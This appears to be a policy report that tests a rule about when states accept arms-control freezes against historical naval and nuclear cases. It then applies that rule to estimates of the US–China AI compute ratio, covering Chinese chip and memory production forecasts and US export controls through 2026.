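Katō Tomosaburō saw the treaty as a way to restrain a much richer rival, but many of his officers saw it as a humiliation. On the day Japan accepted 60%, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, shouted in tears that war with America had begun. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) traces how opposition grew among naval officers during the 1920s, particularly on the Naval General Staff. Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923, and nobody with his authority replaced him.

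The quarrel became public after a second naval conference, in London in 1930. *Return to great power competition* describes how the navy lost control of the public debate, then tried to regain it from 1933 by campaigning in its own name. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) reports that the navy demanded a drastic revision of the limits in 1934 and that Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936. *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*, a September 1934 telegram in the US archives, records that Japan's foreign minister told Neville, the American chargé d'affaires in Tokyo, that Japan had no intention of building a navy as large as Britain's or America's.

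Shares can explain part of this. The United States built fewer warships than the treaty permitted and did not keep pace with Japan's construction between 1921 and 1938. A government looking only at recent building could conclude that Japan would gain from an open race. But the United States still had far more industrial capacity, and once it began to rearm in earnest, Japan's prospects reversed. In a September 1941 paper quoted by Costlow, the Japanese government warned that American naval power would surpass Japan's after the following autumn. Three months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Katō Tomosaburō had accepted a smaller fleet in order to limit American shipbuilding, and Japan removed that limit when it left the freeze.

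### Johnson's offer of a missile freeze, 1964

In January 1964, fifteen months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on their strategic nuclear forces. It would have covered the number and characteristics of missiles, bombers and defensive systems. The freeze would have kept the existing ratio, and the United States then had at least four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union.

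The Soviet Union refused the freeze. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) notes that Moscow turned down Johnson's approaches for serious arms talks until late in his presidency. Meanwhile it built missiles quickly, and by 1972 it had about 1,600 launchers for intercontinental missiles operating or under construction, while the United States had a little over 1,050. The Soviet share of the two countries' total had grown from about a fifth to about three-fifths, or roughly 15% a year for eight years. Under the rule, refusing made sense unless Soviet leaders thought the freeze would avert a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 15%.

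The Soviets could not have been sure of gaining so much, because the result depended partly on the Americans. The United States stopped adding intercontinental missile launchers in 1967. If it had kept building, the Soviet share would have grown more slowly. Washington was offering to lock in an advantage it had reason to think would shrink. Cameron writes that President John F. Kennedy had already come to see American nuclear superiority as less and less useful, because a first strike could no longer prevent devastating retaliation.

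Another good explanation for the refusal is that Johnson wanted the freeze verified, and the Soviet Union had long objected to foreign inspectors on its territory. Eric Edelman, in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, points out that the agreements of the 1970s became possible once the two sides relied on spy planes and satellites instead. So between 1964 and 1972, the Soviet Union caught up and checking a freeze without inspectors became possible. The case fits the rule, but it can't show which of these changes mattered more. The two may also be connected, since inspectors in 1964 would have seen exactly how far behind the Soviet Union was.

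### SALT I, 1972

In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements, known together as SALT I. One was a permanent treaty that restricted defences against ballistic missiles. The other was the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
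| Missiles on submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Cameron gives the first American figure as 1,056, but 1,054 is the usual one. Either side could have more submarine launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, if it dismantled older launchers in exchange.

This time the United States was the side losing ground. The Soviet Union was still building weapons, while opposition to the Vietnam War had turned many in Congress against new ones. In August 1969 the Senate approved money for President Richard Nixon's missile defence system by a single vote. Nixon had wanted the system partly to bargain with. He privately doubted the agreement he eventually signed, but Cameron concludes that it was the best deal available with Congress resisting new programmes. This fits the rule's prediction that a declining state will take a freeze while it can get one.

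It is harder to explain why the Soviet Union signed while its share was still growing. It already had 58% of the launchers, and a share that large cannot grow quickly. If it had added 200 launchers in the following year and the United States none, its share would have risen to about 60%, a relative increase of only 3%. In 1964 it could expect to gain far more by waiting.

Soviet leaders also had goals unrelated to launcher counts. Their greatest concern was American missile defence, which was technically more advanced than their own and could have made each Soviet missile less useful. They got a treaty limiting it, which Nixon had tied to the freeze on launchers. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Cameron cites, thinks they also hoped to turn their new military strength into diplomatic standing. And the freeze would last only five years, so a rising state gave up less than it would have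 under a permanent one.

The United States had its own reason to accept fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. It was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The Interim Agreement counted launchers, so a missile with several warheads counted the same as a missile with one. Nixon's administration expected to have around 3,200 of these warheads when the agreement ran out in 1977. It also kept developing a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and a new bomber. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird insisted on such improvements, and they helped Nixon win over conservatives who disliked the deal.

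SALT I froze the United States at fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, but the United States had more warheads and expected to keep that lead until the agreement expired. That makes SALT I a poor test of how a state behaves when it accepts a smaller share, because American officials cared most about warheads and didn't believe they had accepted a smaller share of those.

The advantage did not last, because the Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, often on larger missiles than the American ones. In 1985 Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, complained that the talks had gone wrong since 1972 because negotiators counted weapons while neglecting changes in technology, including the number of warheads.

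### China and the nuclear talks of 2019–20

In 2019 and 2020, the Trump administration tried to bring China into the talks on what would follow New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It does not appear to have publicly proposed a particular ratio. China refused to take part. In July 2020 Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would happily join if the United States first came down to China's level.

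The United States had about 3,750 warheads in its stockpile in 2020, and the Pentagon put China's total in the low 200s. A freeze at those numbers would have given China between 5% and 6% of the combined total. By 2024 the Pentagon's estimate of the Chinese stockpile had passed 600, or about 14% of the combined total, so China's share had grown by roughly 25% a year. This was much faster than the Soviet Union's growth after 1964, and again the side that was behind and growing refused to freeze.

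Satellite pictures published in 2021 showed that the growth was planned. An article in The National Interest cites an estimate from the Federation of American Scientists that China was building about 300 missile silos, more than Russia had in operation. The article predicts no worthwhile talks until China draws level with the United States and Russia, and suggests that China might not want to stop even then. It contrasts this with 1921, when voters in the rival countries were demanding less military spending. China's government faces no comparable public pressure.

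Still, this case supports the rule less than it seems to. China had also stayed out of US–Soviet and US–Russian limits for decades when its arsenal was small and growing slowly, if at all. It has long said that the countries with the most weapons should cut first. A small arsenal is also safer if rivals don't know exactly where it is, and inspections would make its location harder to hide. Either reason could have led China to refuse in 2020 even if it had not been building new silos. Russia also resisted, calling the American plan to include China a "non-starter", although in 2013 it had asked for other nuclear powers to join before it would make further cuts.

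### Shares, budgets and what the count leaves out

The four cases line up quite well with the rule.

| Freeze offered | State with a reason to wait | Its share then | Its later or possible share | Growth of share per year | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | United States | 36% | 46% by 1926, if Congress paid | 5% | Signed |
| 1964 | Soviet Union | About 20% | About 60% by 1972 | 15% | Refused |
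| 1972 | Soviet Union | 58% | 60% a year later, at 200 launchers a year | 3% | Signed |
| 2019–20 | China | 5–6% | 14% by 2024 | 25% | Refused |

The two states that could expect their share to grow by 15% a year or more refused, and the two that could expect growth of 5% or less signed. This fits the rule, but the figures are rough. They measure different things (tons, launchers and warheads), two rest on assumptions about what a state would have built, and the other two use numbers that nobody knew when the offer was made. A different choice of cases could easily have produced an exception.

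The American decisions also show that a government's forecast depends on a guess about its own politics as well as on its factories. In 1921 the United States had the shipyards, the money and 15 half-built ships, but its expected share still depended on votes in Congress. In 1972 it could have built more launchers, but Nixon could not count on the funds. A rival may judge those politics differently. If Britain had been certain that Congress would refuse to pay, Lloyd George would have had much less reason to accept equality at sea.

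Rivals can misread an offer for the same reason. Harding proposed a freeze partly to improve his chances of getting the ships if the others said no, and Nixon pushed for a new weapons system partly to trade it away. Rivals could not tell from either man's public position when he would have preferred to stop.

The rule must also account for what a freeze leaves out. A state may sign early, even at a poor ratio, if the freeze doesn't count its best asset. MIRVs are the clearest example, but Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, made a similar argument for the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. He told the Senate that the ban might increase the American lead, because the United States was better at underground tests, which were still allowed.

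The Washington treaty had the same kind of gap. Hughes had also wanted to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers and submarines, but France refused, and Britain privately wanted more cruisers. The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not how many a country could have. Japan then built heavy cruisers that were faster and better armed than American ones, and its navy intended them as substitutes for the battleships it had given up.

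So a state weighing a freeze has to compare how its share of what the freeze counts would change over time with how its position in possible substitutes would change. For compute, those substitutes include better algorithms and faster links between chips. A government that expects to lead in them could accept a smaller share of the chips, or an earlier freeze, than its chip forecast alone would suggest.

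## Estimating today's ratio and China's future chip supply

Estimates of the US–China compute ratio published in 2025 and 2026 range from about 5:1 to about 10:1. Much of that spread is probably because analysts count different chips.

### Territory, ownership and use

Inspectors could count the chips on each side's territory, the chips its companies own anywhere, or all the compute its companies can use. Territory is the easiest to check, since data centres are large and hard to move, but this count would leave an American company's chips in Malaysia out of both totals. Inspectors would need sales records to establish ownership. Use is the hardest to verify, because they would need the customer lists of every company that rents out chips.

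*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts compute by owner and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data and gives the same figure for chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Smaller American owners such as xAI and CoreWeave add to the five companies' holdings, so 15 million is a reasonable round number for the United States.

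China's total is harder to estimate. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports from Chinese customers to estimate legal sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and press investigations to count smuggled chips. Documented cases came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million. But most smuggling probably goes undetected. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

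These figures give rough estimates of the ratio at the end of 2025 under different counting rules. The last row assumes, purely for illustration, that Chinese firms rented half a million H100-equivalents from American owners.

| Chips counted as Chinese | US total | China's total | Ratio | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and domestic production | 15 million | 1.2 million | 12.5 to 1 | 7% |
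| The same, plus smuggled chips | 15 million | 1.9 million | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| The same, plus half a million rented chips | 14.5 million | 2.4 million | 6 to 1 | 14% |

China's share nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom solely because the counting rule changes. The estimate of smuggling matters almost as much as the rule. In the middle row, the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling range gives a ratio of about 10 to 1, and the high end gives a little over 5 to 1. Rented compute could move the ratio further than the table shows, since about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were commercially available to rent.

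### Published estimates of the ratio

*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put China's share of the world's compute at about 15% and the share outside both China and the United States at 10%. That leaves 75% for the United States, a ratio of 5 to 1. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes similar shares from Epoch AI and adds that RAND, an American research institute, thinks the gap in high-performance clusters could be as large as tenfold. AllMind, a financial news service, reports that analysts at the brokerage Bernstein put American capacity at 35 zettaFLOPS (1 zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ operations a second) and Chinese capacity at 5. The most recent estimates are from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), which uses 9 to 1, and from Rhodium Group.

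| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Shares of world compute | 5 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | Compute in the United States against all compute Chinese firms can use | 6 to 1 |
| Bernstein, reported by AllMind | Total capacity in operations per second | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | Overall AI compute | 9 to 1 |
| RAND, quoted by Tao | High-performance clusters | Up to 10 to 1 |

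Rhodium Group leaves out American-owned chips abroad but includes whatever compute Chinese firms can rent. Both choices lower the ratio. They make sense for its purpose of studying how much compute Chinese developers can access, but a treaty that used this method would be hard to defend in Washington.

Another method estimates the number of chips in China from what companies there use them for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services would need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running constantly. Chips are rarely that busy, and if they run 55% of the time, the same services need about 431,000. A training cluster brings the total to around 558,000. This is a minimum, because it leaves out spare chips and chips in transit. It is less than a third of the 1.9 million in the middle row of the first table, and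 the difference could be idle stock, unidentified uses, or an error in either method.

China also publishes its own figures. Tao reports that a Chinese industry conference put the country's AI capacity at 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025 and that the market research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of the year. Both figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 0.99 quadrillion operations a second, so the year-end figure equals about 1.05 million H100-equivalents. That is close to Epoch AI's 1.2 million for legal and domestic chips. Beijing could therefore publish an honest count of its declared chips that was still about 700,000 H100-equivalents below what Washington believed it had.

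The total can also mislead about competition between individual developers. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast.

A ratio of 8 to 1 at the end of 2025 is a fair central estimate for the calculations that follow. It counts chips by owner and includes smuggled ones.

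### How yearly additions move the ratio

The ratio between two installed bases rises only when the ratio of that year's additions is higher than the ratio already in place.

In a hypothetical case, the United States starts the year with 100 units of compute and China with 10. The United States adds 60 units and China makes 2.4, so the ratio of additions is 25 to 1. The totals are now 160 and 12.4, and the ratio of total compute has risen from 10 to about 12.9. If China also imports 6 units, it adds 8.4 in all. The ratio of additions is then about 7 to 1, and the ratio of total compute falls to 160 to 18.4, or about 8.7. The ratio would stay at 10 if China added 6 units from production and imports combined, a tenth of what the United States adds.

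At 8 to 1, China gains share only in years when it adds more than one unit for every eight that the United States adds. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. If American owners take 70% of them, the United States adds about 16 million, and China needs to add about 2 million to keep the ratio at 8 to 1. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, so the national total is around 1.1 million. If China added only domestic chips, the ratio would rise to between 10 and 11 to 1 in one year, and higher if the American total included Google's and Amazon's own chips.

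Imports and smuggling fill some of the gap, and Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 in October would be consistent with a year in which they filled about half of it. US export policy could change in a month, but China's own chip production changes more slowly and sets the minimum supply that Beijing can count on.

### What SMIC can print

SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. It prints them on silicon wafers with deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a much shorter wavelength and can print finer patterns. Without ASML's EUV machines, SMIC has to print a single layer in several passes. Each extra pass slows production, raises costs and adds a chance of error.

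Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade, or China to produce its own EUV machines until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay roughly double SMIC's as both companies improve.

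SMIC also discards a larger share of the chips it makes than TSMC does. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC. Larger dies have a lower yield, the share of dies that work, because each is more likely to contain a flaw. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same density of flaws, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12%.

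This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has smaller logic dies than its predecessor, the 910C. Each chip has two, but their size fell from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. In Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. But smaller dies also leave less silicon for calculation, and the 950 has less rated processing power than the 910C.

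Even so, SMIC can probably make enough dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that for AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei was also building its own factories. It spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

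### Memory is the tighter limit

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China makes very little. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have produced more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every die. With only Chinese-made HBM, they expected it to produce 250,000 to 300,000.

Huawei has been relying on stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make its AI chips. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before American export controls took full effect at the end of 2024, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the controls' announcement and the deadline. The 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

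Huawei has also found a partial substitute for HBM. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, five times what domestic HBM alone would have allowed in the SemiAnalysis forecast. Half of them, 750,000, are a version of the 950 that probably uses cheaper, slower memory. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use up the old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026. Only 240,000 rely on Chinese-made HBM. The slower memory makes the cheaper version of the 950 better suited to processing a user's prompt than to generating the reply, which requires fetching data from memory over and over.

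After the stockpile is gone, China's output of AI chips will depend largely on how much HBM CXMT can make. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's projection that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Fewer chips will be finished each year than the year-end figures suggest, because capacity grows during the year and a wafer takes about five months to become a finished AI chip. Epoch AI allows for both delays, which cuts its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Huawei also has to share the memory with Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese designers, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

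### Epoch AI's forecast to 2028

To calculate a company's output of computing power, Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type the company can make from the memory it has, then multiplies each number by that chip's rated processing power relative to an H100. For 2026, Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have about 25 times the computing power of Huawei's 1.5 million. Even at the edges of the uncertainty range, Huawei makes at most 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

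For later years, the group asks what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, with no stockpiles, smuggling or slower memory. The gap in output is then the gap in usable HBM multiplied by the gap in the compute each company gets per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, with Chinese-made HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
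| Total compute output | About 200 times | About 100 times |

China's memory makers would close most of the gap in HBM, but this would raise Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's by only about half as much, because Nvidia is moving to chips with far more processing power per gigabyte of HBM. Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Nvidia would make nearly 100 million.

The 25 in the earlier comparison and the 200 in the table describe the same year. They differ because the table excludes most of the memory that Huawei is using in 2026. Huawei will presumably keep finding some foreign or slower memory, so its actual position in 2028 should be better than 100 to 1. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, which the group considers implausible, Huawei's output would be only 11% of Nvidia's.

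The forecast is quite sensitive to one unreleased product, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes that it will have 256 gigabytes of memory, although early reports put it at a terabyte and later ones at as little as 192 gigabytes. If it needed twice as much memory for the same speed, Nvidia could make only half as many with the same supply of HBM, and the gap in 2028 would be closer to 50 times than 100. The gap is already smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, and it narrows from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028.

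All of these numbers are far above 8 to 1, so the installed-base ratio will keep rising even if the gap in yearly output halves, as Epoch AI expects.

### Huawei's roadmap to 2031

Huawei plans a new Ascend chip every year. It originally aimed to double performance with each of the next two generations, the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. Most of that fourfold gain has to come from packaging, which means wiring more or larger dies together in one unit, because SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%. Each added die makes assembly more likely to fail, and a failed package wastes all the good parts inside it. TSMC is also enlarging its packages, from 5.5 times the size of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

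In September 2026 Huawei announced a faster schedule. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that the company now wants a sevenfold improvement over two generations, partly by designing its chips for less precise arithmetic, which many AI models can tolerate. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia through 2030. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit arithmetic, so gains only in 4-bit calculations wouldn't raise China's total under that measure, though they could help Chinese companies. A treaty would have to specify a precision, and the choice would favour one side.

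In the longer term, Huawei plans to rely on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic to fit more transistors in the same area. It has started with phone chips, and the 2026 model has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. The first Ascend chip with stacked logic is due in 2030, and Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

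Phone chips are much easier to start stacking than AI chips. In the earlier example of a phone chip with a 70% yield, about half of all two-layer stacks would have two good dies. With dies of 800 square millimetres, only 1 or 2% would. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chip, Feynman, in 2028, probably using a 1.6-nanometre process.

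Huawei competes better on whole systems than on single chips. It plans to ship a "SuperPoD" that links 8,192 Ascends, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72 much stronger chips. Linking chips doesn't add to China's total compute, but it can let China use more of that total. Immature software currently reduces how much China can use. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, and they still couldn't complete a training run. A ratio based on rated processing power probably overstates China's usable compute for now, and will overstate it less as Chinese software matures.

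### More optimistic forecasts

A year before this, many people expected Huawei to do better. Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese chips rose from about a tenth of the power of Western ones in 2018 to about a third in 2025. They quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying of China, "We're very, very close," but they disagreed with him. Huang wanted permission to sell to China at the time.

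The plotted trend ended with Huawei's 910C. Engineers who took one apart found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. So the chip that brought China closest to Nvidia relied heavily on Taiwanese and South Korean factories. The next one, which depends much more on SMIC, is weaker.

The sharpest statement of the pessimistic view is *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. It forecasts Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's under two sets of assumptions.

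| | Huawei chips in 2025, 2026 and 2027 | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Median case | 400,000, 1 million, 2 million | Under 3% in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
| Aggressive case | 800,000, 2 million, 4 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, and Patel and colleagues' figure is 805,000, so the assumption McGuire labelled aggressive looks about right for that year. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is midway between the two cases. McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, but the conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output grows faster than Huawei's in both cases.

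SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 5 million chips in 2026 looks much better for China, but Patel and colleagues meant it to show how much the HBM shortage was limiting Huawei's output, not to forecast that output. At about 0.76 H100-equivalents each, 5 million 910Cs would equal 3.8 million H100s, or a sixth of Nvidia's output, which would have been enough for China to gain share immediately. A government that expects the memory shortage to end should therefore forecast a very different ratio from one that expects it to last.

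IDC projects that China's capacity will grow almost 40% a year, from 1,037 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025 to 2,782 in 2028. Converted as before, the 2028 figure is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is less than the 3.9 million China would need by the end of 2026 to hold the ratio at 8 to 1, if the United States reaches 31 million by then.

Rhodium Group's optimistic scenario for Chinese chipmaking is the hardest forecast to reconcile with Epoch AI's work. In it, the ratio falls from 12 to 1 in 2027 to 5 to 1 by 2030, which would require the computing power the two countries add over those three years to be in a ratio below 5 to 1. Epoch AI also tried an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's memory capacity for HBM grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026 and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is about a seventh of what Nvidia should be making in 2028. Because some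 Nvidia chips go to other countries and other Chinese firms also make chips, 7 to 1 between the companies might mean 4 or 5 to 1 between the countries. But that ratio would apply only to chips made in 2030, and only if Nvidia's output had not grown since 2028. A fall to 5 to 1 by 2030 therefore looks unlikely unless foreign chips add to China's supply.

### Why self-sufficiency can rise while China's share falls

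Beijing says it wants self-reliance, and forecasters often track its progress with a self-sufficiency rate, the percentage of China's new AI chips that Chinese companies supply. The rate has risen. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market before export controls and that Huang put its share at 50% in May 2025.

A higher self-sufficiency rate doesn't mean that China has more compute relative to the United States. Suppose that in one year China makes 1 million H100-equivalents and imports another million, while the United States adds 16 million. China is 50% self-sufficient, and the ratio of American to Chinese additions is 8 to 1. Two years later, China makes 2 million and imports only 250,000, while the United States adds 36 million. China's self-sufficiency has risen to 89%, but the ratio of additions is now 16 to 1. The rate doesn't take American purchases into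 account, and it rises when Beijing turns away imports or Washington blocks them, as well as when China builds new factories.

The rate also depends on which chips count as Chinese. A third of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 contain foreign HBM, so they would count as domestic by brand but not by components.

Self-sufficiency still matters for a freeze because the more of its compute China makes itself, the less its future share depends on decisions in Washington. China can then plan more confidently to wait before agreeing to a freeze. A Chinese government that valued this security might accept a few years of falling share to get it. It could therefore turn away American chips and still want a larger share in the 2030s.

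### After 2030

Several of the limits on Chinese production could loosen in the early 2030s. China may have its own EUV machines by then, and LogicFolding would reach AI chips. LogicFolding draws on chip packaging, an industry in which China is already strong after decades of packaging chips for the rest of the world. The export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding layers together. At Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one such tool, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But the controls do cover some of the equipment that Huawei would need to raise yields and to go beyond two layers, which its 2031 target requires.

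Analysts also expect that by 2030 CXMT will triple its production of DRAM, the ordinary memory used to make HBM, and raise the share it devotes to HBM from 9% to more than 30%.

Electricity could matter more than any of these. According to AllMind's account of the Bernstein analysis, China adds more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity a year and could match American compute by 2035, or have more than three times as much if power shortages held back the United States. Bernstein assumes that Chinese chips, now about a quarter as efficient as American ones, become at least half as efficient, and it treats export controls as a serious risk to the forecast. Going from 7 to 1 to parity in nine years would require China's stock to grow about 24% a year relative to America's. None of the forecasts to 2028 show China catching up at close to that rate, so nearly all the catching up would have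 to happen later, at a higher rate.

The ratio could fall quickly once it began to fall, because old chips soon become a small part of a fast-growing total. If the ratio were 12 to 1 at the end of 2030, the American stock then grew by 40% a year, and Chinese factories improved enough that the United States added only twice as much computing power as China each year, the ratio would be below 3 to 1 within three years. China's share of the two countries' combined computing power would have risen from 8% to 26%.

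If China relies only on chips it makes itself, it can expect its share of computing power to fall for several years, after which the share may rise steeply. Whether that rise is worth waiting for depends on how likely it is, how much danger the two countries would face in the meantime, and how many foreign chips China can get before its own factories catch up.

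## Estimating what US export controls do to the ratio

How many foreign chips China can get depends largely on rules that the US government can rewrite within weeks. Forecasting the compute ratio therefore requires predicting US policy, as well as whether the Chinese government will let its companies buy the chips that the US allows them to.

As a baseline, Epoch AI's estimates of chip output imply that if China gained no foreign chips in 2026, it would end the year with about 3 million H100-equivalents and the United States with about 31 million, a ratio of 10.3 to 1.

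### From October 2022 to December 2026

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, then tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. Since 2025, the US government has both tightened and loosened them.

| Date | What changed | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
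| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Up |
| October 2023 | Wider limits, which caught slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Up |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more equipment | Up, but only after China used its stockpile |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, plus new checks on foreign foundries | None from the first; the second closed off a source of Chinese chips |
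| April to July 2025 | Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, then agreed to license them | Up, then down |
| December 2025 | President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 | None until licences followed |
| January 2026 | BIS set a volume limit for the H200, and Beijing told buyers to hold off | Down, by less than the limit allowed |
| November 2026 | BIS restricted rented compute overseas | Up, if chips count toward their users |

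The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these measures. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), it aimed to keep the training of the largest models in the United States and trusted partner countries. It capped chip exports to a middle tier of countries and required the big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed AI computing power in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

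Congress may go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS direct authority over remote access. The November rule limits such access only indirectly, by restricting exports of the chips that data centres rent out. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. Bills that have not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

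### Chip sales

A legal sale raises China's share once the buyer switches the chips on, usually within months. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated processing power, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent.

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the United States received a quarter of the revenue. The BIS rule that followed in January capped exports of a chip at half the volume American customers had bought. IFP estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, nearly all of them H200s. Another million H100-equivalents would have given China about 4 million at the end of 2026 and lowered the ratio from 10.3:1 to 7.8:1. The ratio was about 8:1 at the end of 2025, so the decision could have determined whether China's share rose or fell over the year.

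IFP also calculated that a million chips would be about four times what China could make itself in 2026. That implies domestic output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of what Epoch AI now expects. If Epoch AI is right, the H200s would nearly double China's supply of new chips rather than increase it several times over.

The licensing policy limits sales in two ways. Washington reportedly allows each customer no more than 75,000 H200s, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, so it would take at least 14 buyers to reach a million. The limit on total sales depends on American purchases of an older-generation chip, so it will stop rising as those customers switch to newer chips.

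Beijing then restricted purchases by Chinese companies. In January 2026, the press reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to import H200s, and that the government had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Later that month, the press reported that the government had approved some purchases by the largest companies.

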